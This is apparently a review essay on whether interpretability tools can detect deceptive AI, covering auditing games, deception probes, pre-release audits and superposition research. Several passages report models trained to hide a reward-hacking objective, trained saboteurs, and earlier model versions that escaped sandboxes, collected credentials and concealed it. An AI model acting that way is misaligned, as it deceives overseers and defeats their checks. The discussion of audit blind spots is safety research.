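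The result is impressive, but it may be better evidence about planted triggers than about deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, cite the follow-up as a sign that a model with a planted trigger may only have a conditioned reflex. They borrow a distinction from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators through the shape of its body. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets it into the garden, without any idea of what its owner believes. A poker player bluffs to change what another player believes. The dangerous kind of AI deception resembles the bluff, and a detector that works on reflexes may fail on it.

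It is often hard to tell whether a model planned to deceive or only learned a misleading habit. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor did not penalise. It might have planned this, or it might have acquired a habit of using harsher words about some nationalities without being aware of the reason. Smith and colleagues thought the habit more likely but considered the question open. They suggest changing what a model believes about its situation and checking whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

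Two further problems affect the labels. Researchers often get models to deceive by putting them in a fictional scenario, which the model may treat as an instruction to play a part. A prompt may also change what the model believes, so an apparent lie may be an honest mistake. Smith and colleagues conclude that researchers lack the confidently labelled examples they need to validate a detector. They consider remedies such as using real cases of deception or looking only for statements the model believes to be false to be valuable but insufficient. Most of these problems would also affect a detector that used only a model's answers, so they are not a reason to prefer behavioural methods.

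### Auditing for a hidden objective

In 2025, Anthropic ran an auditing game of the sort Hubinger had recommended, in which four teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. The objective was to exploit biases in reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training in place of human judges. Anthropic first trained the model on invented documents that described 52 of these biases, such as giving higher scores to answers that end with film recommendations. It then trained the model to exploit the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

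People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. To compare methods over many attempts, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) gave the same task to an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. It tended to stick with an early idea. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The interpretability tools and the search of the training data were key to finding the objective.

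These results support the claim that interpretability can help find a hidden problem, but they also show that an unsuccessful search would prove little. A method that finds the problem 42% of the time misses it 58% of the time, so R can't exceed about 1.7. If real deception were this hard to find, a search that found nothing would reduce a 20% risk to about 13% at best. The true figure could be higher or lower, since Anthropic had developed the agent on the same game and warned that planted behaviours may not resemble natural ones.

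Anthropic's researchers later rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights anyone can download (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). They left five biases out of the later training, but the model exploited those too, which suggests it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits. They also trained it more heavily not to reveal its biases. In the original game, having the model write a user's message revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples, and having it continue a description of its own odd behaviour did so in 11.4%. Both methods almost never worked on the new model.

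The team then looked at the 20 sparse autoencoder features most active when the model begins its reply. One of them became active when the model exploited quite different biases, such as by recommending a film or writing a number with needless decimal places. It was also active on the invented documents that described the biases. In the original Llama model, however, this feature mostly responded to technical text, including chemistry. The researchers already knew the secret when they noticed the pattern, and were unsure whether it would have led an auditor to the answer.

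AuditBench, the larger set of 56 models described earlier, also gave mixed results. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the best interpretability tool was an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In one group of models it beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 hidden behaviours, and it raised the detection of opposition to AI regulation from 0% to 88%. But its answers were sometimes too vague to use. Some other tools, in particular steering a model to be more honest, occasionally suggested misbehaviour that wasn't there. All 56 models have a hidden behaviour, so the success rates measure how well auditors find a problem but not how often they would report one in a model that has none. Both rates are needed to judge how likely a reported problem is to be real.

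### Nanda's essay of May 2025

Nanda's *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) responds to an argument he had once believed. The argument was that a deceiver would find its internal processes much harder to fake than its answers, so interpretability offers a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He cited *The Urgency of Interpretability*, by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, as an example. Nanda first presented his essay as a reply to the claim that interpretability was the *only* reliable path, then corrected this because Amodei had not gone quite that far.

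Nanda accepted that behavioural tests have deep flaws, but argued that people who stressed those flaws were judging interpretability by a lower standard. He suggested that high reliability might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and expected neither approach to reach that level for superintelligent systems without a breakthrough. His reasons included several from the 2023 debate: tools miss things and introduce errors, and there is no known right answer to check an explanation against. He still expected models to contain many messy rules of thumb. He guessed that deception would be in the cleaner mechanisms, but couldn't be sure.

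His strongest reason was that proving a negative is hard, since nobody can say whether understanding even 99% of a model would be enough. Like Greenblatt, he was more hopeful about demonstrating misalignment, but he wrote that failing to demonstrate it "tells us little".

Nanda still wanted interpretability as one of several imperfect safeguards. Probes take little enough compute to run on every conversation, so a developer could use them as a first check and follow up with a slower, more accurate method when a probe flags something. Interpretability might also suggest explanations for strange behaviour, which researchers could then confirm by other means. It can be useful without being more accurate than the other methods, provided it fails on different cases. A second check adds almost nothing if it misses the same models as the first, but if their failures are independent, likelihood ratios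 of 10 and 5 combine to give 50, which would reduce the 20% risk to 0.5%.

He was unsure of his forecast, especially about what large numbers of AI researchers might achieve, since they could inspect every feature in detail or invent better methods.

Most commenters agreed with Nanda, but some proposed ways around the problem. One suggested that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part, leaving out the rest and any deception in it. Others replied that existing explanations cover perhaps 20–50% of the tiny pieces they address, and that features which make sense individually might still combine into something harmful. Another commenter mentioned a deception probe with 95–99% accuracy by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming. Nanda answered that he would be shocked if probes gave more than 99% confidence on new generations of models and in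 situations unlike those used to develop them.

A third commenter worried that recent experiments had made behavioural methods look more effective than they are. Companies train released models to seem friendly much more thoroughly than researchers train their test models, so a real product's answers may reveal less about it than its internals do. The replication of the hidden-objective model gives this some support, because extra training in concealment defeated the methods that relied on the model's output, while the sparse autoencoder still gave a clue.

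### Interpretability in audits before release

AI companies now use these methods on models they are about to release. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of Anthropic's April 2026 audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the company trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model and estimated which features most influenced the model's behaviour. These features included ones labelled "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

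The audit also examined the model's behaviour, using about 30 measures and 2,300 sessions, according to *Overview*, from the same set of summaries. Earlier versions of the model had broken out of restricted environments, collected passwords and other credentials, and covered up what they had done. The final version did these things far less often. Anthropic used the model's internals to study why it acted recklessly, and found that activity associated with positive emotions made it more impulsive.

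In June 2026, Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5 reported that the model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Interpretability analyses indicated that it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. Nanda had hoped for this sort of evidence, which helps distinguish a careless mistake from a knowing violation. It also avoids part of Segerie's objection, because the researchers interpreted the model's internal activity during a particular act instead of judging a feature by its name alone. But people could already see this behaviour, and deception that leaves no outward trace is harder to find.

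Behavioural testing can be enough to catch a model that makes no effort to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a human auditor examined three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two harmless ones, without knowing which was which. With about 2,100 test transcripts from an automated agent to draw on, the auditor identified all five correctly within two hours, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model. The agent's own reports and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because clear evidence in individual transcripts got lost in the averages. None of the saboteurs had been trained to conceal their sabotage, and the team proposed testing hidden sabotage and models that recognise a test next.

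## Why superposition came to be called the main obstacle

The explanations researchers had produced by 2023 covered too little of a model to rule out deception, and each one took experts a long time to produce. Olah's team at Anthropic thought both problems had the same cause. On their account, neurons are hard to read because they are the wrong units to study. A network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons, in overlapping directions.

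In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that superposition occurs in small artificial networks. They didn't present the idea as new, but they knew of no earlier work that had clearly demonstrated it.

### The toy model

Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so the team invented some and trained small networks to store them. The input is a list *x* of *n* numbers, one for each feature. Each feature is active with a small probability *p*, in which case it takes a random value between 0 and 1; otherwise it is 0. Features with a low *p* are called sparse.

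The network has to squeeze the *n* numbers into a list *h* of only *m* numbers, with *m* smaller than *n*, and then recover the originals:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction in which the network stores feature *i*. To read the feature back, the network measures how far *h* points in that direction and adds a learned constant bᵢ, the bias. ReLU is a common operation in neural networks that replaces negative numbers with 0. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by the importance Iᵢ of each feature:

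L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The weights reflect that some features matter more than others. For example, a network that classifies dog breeds does worse if it misses a floppy ear than if it misses a cloud.

Two features at right angles don't affect each other, but *m* dimensions allow only *m* such directions. Any further feature must overlap with others and disturb their readings, which the team calls interference. Without the ReLU, storing an extra feature is never worth the interference, so the network keeps the *m* most important features and drops the rest. The ReLU can make it worthwhile by letting the network erase some of the interference.

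### Two features in one dimension

In the smallest case, *h* is a single number and the network has two features to store. It can keep only the first (W = [1, 0]), keep only the second (W = [0, 1]), or store both in opposite directions (W = [1, −1]), which gives h = x₁ − x₂.

Suppose the network stores both features and only the first is active, with a value of 0.8. Then *h* is 0.8, and the two readings are 0.8 and −0.8. The ReLU turns the second into 0, so both outputs are correct. If the second feature is also active, with a value of 0.5, *h* falls to 0.3. The network then outputs 0.3 and 0, each wrong by 0.5.

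Storing both features therefore causes errors only when they are active together, which happens with probability p². Dropping a feature causes an error whenever that feature is active, which happens with probability p. If the biases are zero, the average losses are:

- I₂p/3 for dropping the second feature
- I₁p/3 for dropping the first
- (I₁ + I₂)p²/6 for storing both

When features are rare, p² is much smaller than p, and storing both is best. When they are common, the result depends on importance. With the first feature's importance fixed at 1, the cheapest choices are:

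| Importance of the second feature | Each feature active 50% of the time | Each feature active 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Drop the second | Store both |
| 1 | Store both | Store both |
| 10 | Give the second its own dimension and drop the first | Store both |

Elhage and colleagues compared the same three options mathematically and trained networks over a range of sparsities and importances. The trained networks broadly matched the theory. The change from one outcome to another was abrupt, and the team compared it to a phase change such as water freezing.

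### Five features in two dimensions

The outcome again depended on sparsity when the network had two dimensions in which to store five features of differing importance. When every feature was always active, the network stored the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each was active 20% of the time, it stored four features as two opposite pairs and dropped the fifth. At 10%, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

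To see how the pentagon works, label the features A to E in order around it and give each direction a length of 1. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart and overlap by cos 72° ≈ 0.31. The others are 144° apart and overlap by cos 144° ≈ −0.81. If only A is active, with a value of 1, the readings with zero biases are:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ReLU | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
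| After the ReLU | 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |

The ReLU removes the negative overlaps, but B and E still appear weakly present. A slightly negative bias reduces these false readings. It would also weaken the true reading, so the trained network's directions are a little longer to compensate.

In a further experiment, all five features were equally important and each was active 5% of the time. At least one of a feature's two neighbours is therefore active 9.75% of the time (1 − 0.95²), and can cause a false reading of this kind. The false reading is usually well below 0.31, because an active neighbour rarely has its full value.

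The ReLU can't correct every error. If A and C are both active at 1, C's negative overlap reduces A's reading to 0.19, which the ReLU leaves unchanged because it is still positive. Sparsity makes such collisions rare. If each of the five features has a 5% chance of being active, two or more are active together only 2.3% of the time, compared with 81% if each has a 50% chance.

A rarer feature is easier to store in overlap with others, but also less useful to store. When the team made one of the five features about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the network dropped it and the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs.

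### What might carry over to real networks

Language models have thousands of dimensions and represent many things that rarely come up in text. Elhage and colleagues mention that these include people as obscure as some of the paper's own authors, who presumably appear in far fewer than one in a million tokens. The paper derives a limit on how many features *m* dimensions can hold, using results from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. The limit is proportional to m / (p ln(1/p)), where p is the probability that a feature is active. Making every feature ten times rarer, from 1% to 0.1%, raises the limit almost sevenfold.

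Real networks compute with features as well as store them, so the team trained networks with 40 neurons to calculate the absolute values of 100 features. Each neuron responded to a single feature when the features were common, and to several when they were very rare. In between, some neurons responded to one feature and others to many, as in real image classifiers. The team suggested that a trained network may be a noisy simulation of a much larger one in which every feature has its own neuron.

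Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI repeated parts of the work before it was published and got the same basic results, so there was little doubt about the findings on toy networks. Elhage and colleagues were much less sure about real networks. They thought superposition would probably occur in them too, but that the pentagons and other neat shapes might not.

### How one problem came to stand for many

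If superposition is why neurons are polysemantic, then studying them more carefully won't help, because a neuron's activity is a mixture of features. Before this work, polysemantic neurons could look like leftover problems that researchers might deal with one at a time. The weights between neurons are equally hard to interpret. Olah's team could explain InceptionV1's car detector only because the neurons feeding it each had a clear meaning. Even very simple methods become risky. For example, a researcher might check for deception by testing whether a model's activations resemble those on known examples of deception, but in superposition, activations can look similar because unrelated features overlap.

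Elhage and colleagues connected superposition with safety in a section on strategy. They wanted to be confident that a model would never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people. The most promising approach they saw was to list all of the model's features, a plan later known as enumerative safety. In a network without superposition, researchers could do this by listing the neurons. If the network did have superposition, a complete list of feature directions would usually let them convert its activations into those of a hypothetical larger network without it. The team therefore called any method that could list all the features a "solution to superposition".

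Under this definition, solving superposition requires a complete list of features, which is close to what critics such as Segerie thought researchers would never get. Showing that features overlap, or untangling some of them, would not be enough. The team also ruled out the easier approach of studying only a narrow set of inputs. Features that often occur together tended to be at right angles in the toy networks, so a researcher could study such a set as if there were no superposition. But a claim about safety has to hold for all inputs, including ones unlike the training data.

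In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) described what might become possible if researchers overcame superposition. He called the essay extremely speculative, and wrote it partly to answer the worry that studying one small circuit at a time could never work for a model with millions of neurons. He compared circuits to axioms, which mathematicians can return to when checking a claim but rarely use in their daily work. He expected researchers to build larger units on top of circuits, much as anatomists talk about organs as well as cells.

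He had some evidence from image classifiers. Their features often come in families, such as curve detectors for different angles, and the weights between the members follow the same pattern. Related neurons also tend to connect with one another, so a map of the connections might sort millions of features into regions. Many features recur in different networks, so work on one model could save work on the next.

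Olah thought language models probably contained similar structure, hidden by superposition. A network keeps interference low by overlapping features that have little to do with each other, which scatters related features among unrelated ones. Using AI to write the explanations, as OpenAI had just done with GPT-4, would not avoid the problem, since the AI would still need meaningful units to explain. Olah also worried about relying on one AI to audit another.

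Olah wanted to be able to claim, for safety, that a model will never lie or manipulate people. He saw a possible path "if we can solve both superposition and scalability", and said it had a significant chance of not working. Even Olah, then, saw scalability as a second obstacle. Superposition came first because he hoped larger structures would make the work scalable, and no one could find those structures until superposition was solved. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, he said that the research's impact on safety would increasingly "rise or fall" on the question of superposition, though he thought some valuable work was possible without an answer.

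Calling superposition the main obstacle gave the field the kind of plan that Greenblatt had found missing in much safety research, and it could explain why useful tools had not yet appeared. But the tools would also be missing if the field's approach didn't work. To find out which explanation was right, someone had to make progress on superposition and see whether useful tools followed.

### Three proposed solutions

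Elhage and colleagues proposed three approaches:

1. **Build models without superposition.** In the toy networks this was easy. Adding a penalty for large activations to the loss removed the superposition, though the network then stored fewer features and made larger errors. A language model would probably lose a lot of ability in the same way. One possible remedy was a mixture of experts, a design in which only some groups of neurons run on each input, so that a model can afford many more neurons.
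2. **Find the features afterwards.** Researchers would train a model normally and then search its activations for a large set of directions, of which only a few are active at a time. This leaves the model's performance alone. But nobody knows how many directions to look for, and the computation is huge, with data on perhaps millions of neurons over billions of tokens.
3. **Combine the two.** Developers would train a model with less superposition, which might make the remaining features easier to find.

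The abrupt transitions in the toy networks gave the team some hope for the first approach, because they suggested that superposition can disappear completely under the right conditions rather than only weaken gradually. A model without superposition would be useful for research even if it performed badly, because researchers would know its features and could use them to check their methods.

Anthropic later found counterexamples that convinced it sparse activations were not enough to prevent polysemantic neurons, and by May 2023 it was concentrating on the second approach. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) reported that small experiments on real models had been interesting but inconclusive, and that solutions would not be "extremely low-hanging fruit". The team was preparing a larger study, hoping either to find superposition in real models or to gain a strong reason to doubt the method.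 Eight months after the toy models, the researchers most committed to the idea still thought that superposition in real networks had not yet been established.

### The complaint that the problem was old

In *EIS V* (2023), Casper objected that much of this work repeated earlier research under new names. He noted that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues had written in 2012 about "entangled" representations, in which single neurons mix several properties of the input. Many researchers had since tried to disentangle them, and there was already a survey of their methods. In 2016, Arora and colleagues had used both "polysemous" and "superposition" to describe how a language model stores words with several meanings. A 1989 neuroscience paper had discussed how a group of neurons can represent more things than it has neurons.

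Casper thought Olah's articles of 2017 and 2020 had largely ignored this literature. He acknowledged that the toy models paper discussed it much more thoroughly, but complained that *Softmax Linear Units*, from the same team, presented its method as newer than it was. The method makes neurons in a layer compete with each other, which researchers had already tried as a way to disentangle them. He was mainly concerned that two groups were now working on the same problem without reading each other's work. One commenter disagreed with him about how much harm this did, and argued that restating an old problem in new terms can be valuable in itself.

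The complaint about neglected work seems fair, but Casper went too far in treating superposition and entanglement as the same thing. Suppose one feature raises two neurons equally, and another raises the first neuron and lowers the second by the same amount. Each neuron responds to both features, so the representation is entangled. But the features' directions are at right angles, so a rotation would give each feature its own neuron. In superposition there are more features than dimensions, so no rotation can do this.

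Elhage and colleagues also noted that the older research often assumed that a few important variables, such as an object's position or the lighting, explain most of the data. They conjectured that if a network instead relies on a vast number of rare features, none of which matters much by itself, superposition might explain why disentangling has proved so difficult. This gave researchers in the older field a reason to read the newer work.

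### Conjecture's rival account

Conjecture questioned whether directions were the right units. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) started from an experiment on InceptionV1. They took the activations that an image of a cougar produced in one layer and multiplied them all by the same number. This doesn't change their direction, so if direction alone carried the meaning, the network should still have classified the image as a cougar. When the number was large enough, the network classified it as a cheetah instead.

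A ReLU neuron is off below a threshold, and its output grows steadily above it. Two such neurons can divide the space of possible inputs into four regions, called polytopes, according to which neurons are on. A large network divides it into an enormous number. Within one polytope the network is a linear function and a direction keeps its meaning, but enlarging the activations can move them into another polytope, where the same direction has different effects. Black and colleagues therefore proposed groups of neighbouring polytopes as the basic units of analysis.

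The team tested several predictions. If boundaries separate meanings, there should be more of them between activations for images of different classes than for images of the same class. This was true of the trained network and not of an untrained one, though the difference was small. The team also expected the network's answer to change where boundaries were dense, but this mostly failed. Boundaries were densest when the team shrank the activations, but the answer often changed when the team enlarged them, where boundaries were sparse. The team also found directions in GPT-2 small that seemed to keep a single meaning across many polytopes, which supports the view it was criticising.

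In the comments on the Alignment Forum version, one reader pointed out that transformers rescale their activations before each layer. Rescaling preserves directions but can move the activations into another polytope, so training should favour storing information as directions. Black and colleagues thought this reasonable, but replied that each layer is still non-linear and that explanations would probably have to account for it. Another reader asked how polytopes could help separate "duck" from "sunny day" in a photograph that shows both, since a network that uses directions can just add the two. The team agreed that this was a major question to answer before polytopes could be really useful.

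Polytopes describe a ReLU network exactly, and the cougar experiment shows that directions do not. But a person can only understand a large network by breaking it into parts that make sense separately, and Conjecture had no way to do this with polytopes. The team was unsure whether the idea was worth the added complexity. Sharkey was soon using sparse autoencoders to search for directions, an approach Anthropic also chose.

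Other evidence from the time favoured the linear view, that models represent features as directions. Researchers had trained a language model on moves in the board game Othello, and early results suggested that it represented the board non-linearly. Nanda then found a linear representation. Anthropic considered this perhaps the strongest evidence yet for the linear view, because that view had correctly predicted a result that went against the existing evidence.

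### Counting features without a definition

Superposition means that a network has more features than dimensions, so to confirm it in a real model, someone has to know what counts as a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions:

- **Any function of the input.** This is too broad. "Cat" and "car" seem to be features, but it would also admit "cat plus car".
- **Any property that people can understand.** This excludes things that a model may know and people don't, such as an undiscovered pattern in how proteins fold.
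- **Any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron.** The team worked with this definition, but called it slightly circular. It also can't be checked directly, because the large enough network may not exist.

They did not want to settle on a definition of "feature" too early. Olah said in his talk that he did not have a very compelling one. He thought of a feature as a fundamental unit of the network's computation but did not know how to make this precise. In May 2023, Anthropic wrote that "we don't really know what a 'feature' is", although its research depended on the concept.

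How to count features is a practical problem as well as a philosophical one. Because a curve can have any angle, a network that detects curves might be said to have one feature for curves, ten for different ranges of angles, or infinitely many. Researchers searching for features have to choose how many directions to look for, and if they choose too many, the search may split one true feature into several. Without knowing the right number, they can't tell when their list of features is complete, and the safety argument depended on a complete list.

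Anthropic suggested defining features as the parts that give the shortest total description of the activations. A longer list of features takes more space to write down, but it can make each activation simpler to describe. On artificial data, the total description was shortest when the list had the true number of features. The team thought finding the same pattern in a real model would be significant evidence that "real features" exist.

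### Evidence from real models

Polysemantic neurons are very common in real networks. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, every serious attempt to interpret neurons in realistic models has found polysemantic ones. In OpenAI's study of GPT-2, GPT-4's descriptions accounted for more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7% of the total.

But polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, and the same post gives three other ways they can arise. In the first, which is the only one that would be easy to fix, the features are at right angles to each other but don't line up with the neurons, as in the two-neuron example above. In the second, the network stores features in a non-linear way. In the third, it represents things in a way that doesn't break down into features at all.

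Better evidence came in 2023, when Wes Gurnee and colleagues trained probes that could use only a few neurons at a time in the Pythia language models. Many single neurons responded to unrelated things, but small groups of them identified a concept cleanly, as one would expect if the network spreads features over several neurons and lets them overlap. The clearest cases were simple linguistic features in early layers. The models also had neurons with a single clear meaning, so real networks seem to store some features in their own neurons and others in overlapping groups, as the toy networks did at intermediate sparsity.

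Sparse autoencoders later extracted many readable directions from much larger models, often far more than the layer had dimensions. That fits the hypothesis, but researchers choose the number of directions in advance, so that number doesn't show how many features the model has. The results also don't show that the model learned these features, because sparse autoencoders give similar results on transformers with random weights. This may be because text already contains many sparse properties and random layers preserve them. There is now good evidence that language models store some features in superposition, but much less evidence that a complete list of features exists.

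## Whether solving superposition would make the research useful

In the December 2023 dialogue, Nanda suggested that even if explanations of current models were a mess, the cause might be superposition in their neurons and attention heads, which better tools could resolve. Shlegeris replied that this defence was coherent but needed "a totally different justification" from the claim that existing results looked promising. Someone who blames superposition for poor results can't also cite those results as a reason for hope, and has to argue that the research will do better once superposition is solved.

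Shlegeris did not demand a full plan from every project. He wanted research to have either a practical task on which it could show improvement or a clear argument that it would eventually be useful, and he worried about work that had neither. The appeal to superposition is an argument about eventual usefulness, and it has three premises:

1. Superposition is the main cause of the poor results.
2. Researchers can undo it.
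3. Undoing it would give them something that simpler methods don't.

Two months earlier, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) had provided the best evidence so far that researchers could undo superposition. It also gave a reason to doubt that superposition was the only cause of neurons responding to unrelated things. When the Anthropic team trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, individual neurons still responded this way.

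Suppose a model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and must predict the next word in four equally common situations, each with its own correct word. If the neuron fires in one situation, the model gets that word right and guesses among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it fires in two situations, the model always guesses between two words, and the average loss falls to ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron with two meanings, which is why the team had turned to extracting features from ordinary models.

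### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder leaves the model unchanged and learns to rewrite its activations in terms of a large set of features, called a dictionary. Given a list *x* of activations from one layer, it works as follows:

1. The encoder calculates how strongly each feature is present: f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + bₑ). Here Wₑ, b and bₑ are learned numbers. The ReLU lets most features be completely absent.
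2. The decoder rebuilds the activations by adding up the features' directions: x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ. Each dᵢ is a direction of length 1.
3. Training adjusts all the learned numbers to minimise L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ.

The first term of the loss measures the error in the rebuilt activations. The second is the sparsity penalty, which raises the loss when features are used, and λ sets its weight.

Without the penalty, the features would be barely constrained, because a dictionary with more features than neurons can rebuild the same activations in infinitely many ways. Suppose a layer has two neurons, both with an activation of 3. The autoencoder could use one feature for each neuron, each with a strength of 3, or a single feature pointing midway between them, with a strength of about 4.2. Both options rebuild the activations exactly, but the penalty is 6λ for the pair and about 4.2λ for the single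 feature. If the two neurons often fire together, training will favour the single feature.

Bricken and colleagues worried that existing, more powerful methods of finding such dictionaries might recover features that the model itself could not access. An autoencoder's encoder, by contrast, is about as powerful as one of the model's own layers.

### Anthropic's one-layer model

The team studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, which it called perhaps the simplest language model that nobody really understood. The team trained autoencoders on 8 billion samples of the neurons' activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and looked most closely at one with 4,096. It excluded from its analysis the about 11% of those features that were never or almost never active.

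One feature responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. No single neuron was equivalent, and the most similar one responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

The team had picked this feature because it was easy to check, so they also tested how readable the features were in general. One author rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. A score above 8 meant an explanation was quite good. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, which meant he couldn't guess what the typical neuron represented. Claude, Anthropic's language model, then wrote descriptions and used them to predict which words each feature or neuron made more likely. It was right 74% of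 the time for features and 58% for neurons, while random guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

Replacing the neurons' activations with the rebuilt ones avoided 79% of the increase in loss caused by switching the neurons off. With the largest dictionary, the figure was 94.5%. These figures measure how much the dictionary preserves, regardless of whether anyone understands its features. Scoring the written descriptions instead would require a language model to predict every feature's activity on every token. The team estimated that this would cost $12,500 to $25,000 for 100,000 features on one text of 4,096 tokens.

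Larger dictionaries divided features into narrower ones, which the team called feature splitting. A dictionary with 512 features had one that responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A dictionary with 4,096 features had three. One responded mostly to letters and another mostly to digits. The team couldn't make sense of the third until they noticed that it responded to base64 that encoded readable text. A dictionary with 16,384 features had many more for base64. One large dictionary had over a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts.

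Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a model's true features come in clusters of similar ones, and that a small dictionary gives a useful summary of them. If so, finding the exact number of features matters less than people had thought. Such a summary may be enough for a rough picture, but it is a problem for enumerative safety because it may merge a dangerous feature with similar but harmless ones. In the dialogue, Greenblatt cited feature splitting as support for his worry that a label such as "French" leaves out much of what a neuron does.

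Like Olah in his essay earlier that year, the team expected scale to remain a fundamental barrier even if autoencoders completely solved superposition.

### Whether the features belong to the model

Lucius Bushnaq, commenting on the dialogue, doubted that autoencoders find the variables a model uses. He imagined a model that draws animals using fifty quantities, such as size, furriness and length of tail. An autoencoder trained on its activations would probably find features for "giraffe" and "elephant" and, with a larger dictionary, "fat giraffe". Such features are sparse, because a drawing usually shows only one animal, whereas all fifty quantities matter to every drawing. A person could easily understand the features but would learn little from them about how the model draws.

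Another commenter, nostalgebraist, replied that language models are different because they do a huge number of tasks but only about one at a time. A dictionary that must also cover Latin grammar and computer code doesn't have room for a thousand separate animals, so it may do better to store the fifty quantities, which would be inactive whenever the model was doing something else. This is a good answer for a dictionary of limited size, but feature splitting suggests that the problem could return as dictionaries grow. Bricken and colleagues had wondered whether the sparsity penalty was producing features such as "'the' in physics" where the model represented the word and the subject separately.

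One way to investigate this is to train an autoencoder on a model with random weights. Sam Marks reported in the comments that he and two collaborators had done so with a small language model. The best features responded to single words, and most showed no pattern. Anthropic had a similar result. Later, trained and random transformers received similar automated ratings, which was less reassuring.

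The effects of changing a feature are better evidence. Anthropic's autoencoder was trained only on the model's activations, not on what the model did with them afterwards. Yet turning a feature up or down changed the model's output in the way the feature's description implied. This shows that the model uses the information in the feature, though "giraffe" in Bushnaq's example would pass the same test.

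### Comparisons with probes

By 2025 researchers had built autoencoders for much larger models and could test whether these worked better than simpler tools. Nanda, who had made the argument from superposition in 2023, took part in two of the main comparisons.

One came from his team at Google DeepMind, which reasoned that if autoencoders would ever help with ambitious goals, they should already make something new possible. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues described trying to detect harmful intent in users' prompts to Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter model. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts. Some of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks, tricks for getting a model to comply, and some of the harmless ones contained dangerous text but asked only for something like a word count.

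The main test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that the probes had not seen. The team expected autoencoders to do well here. An ordinary probe can use any pattern in the activations, including coincidental patterns in the training data, while a probe restricted to a few meaningful features should be less likely to go wrong.

Instead, the ordinary linear probe was almost perfect on the new prompts, scoring 0.999. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. A probe that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe that used about 20 features could, but it did noticeably worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half of the gap. The team also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's rebuilt activations.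 These scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower than probes trained on the originals, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost relevant information.

The DeepMind team was unsure how to interpret its result. The autoencoder might have failed to learn the right concepts, or harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts. The team also became less sure that even a perfect autoencoder should beat a linear probe at this task. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about the tools of 2025 than about what fully solving superposition would achieve.

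Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a much broader comparison on 113 datasets, with tasks ranging from recognising basketball players to judging whether one sentence follows from another. They asked whether a practitioner who already had five ordinary kinds of probe would get better results by adding autoencoder probes. To avoid choosing winners with hindsight, they picked the best probe for each task using validation data and then applied it to new examples.

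With plenty of data, the practitioner would have picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would have fallen slightly. The team then made the tasks harder by using as few as two training examples, making one answer much rarer than the other, or giving some examples the wrong label. Like DeepMind, it also tried new kinds of examples. Autoencoders gave no overall advantage in any of these conditions. One feature that detected the phrase "living room" scored 0.99 in English but 0.64 after the team translated the text into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase.

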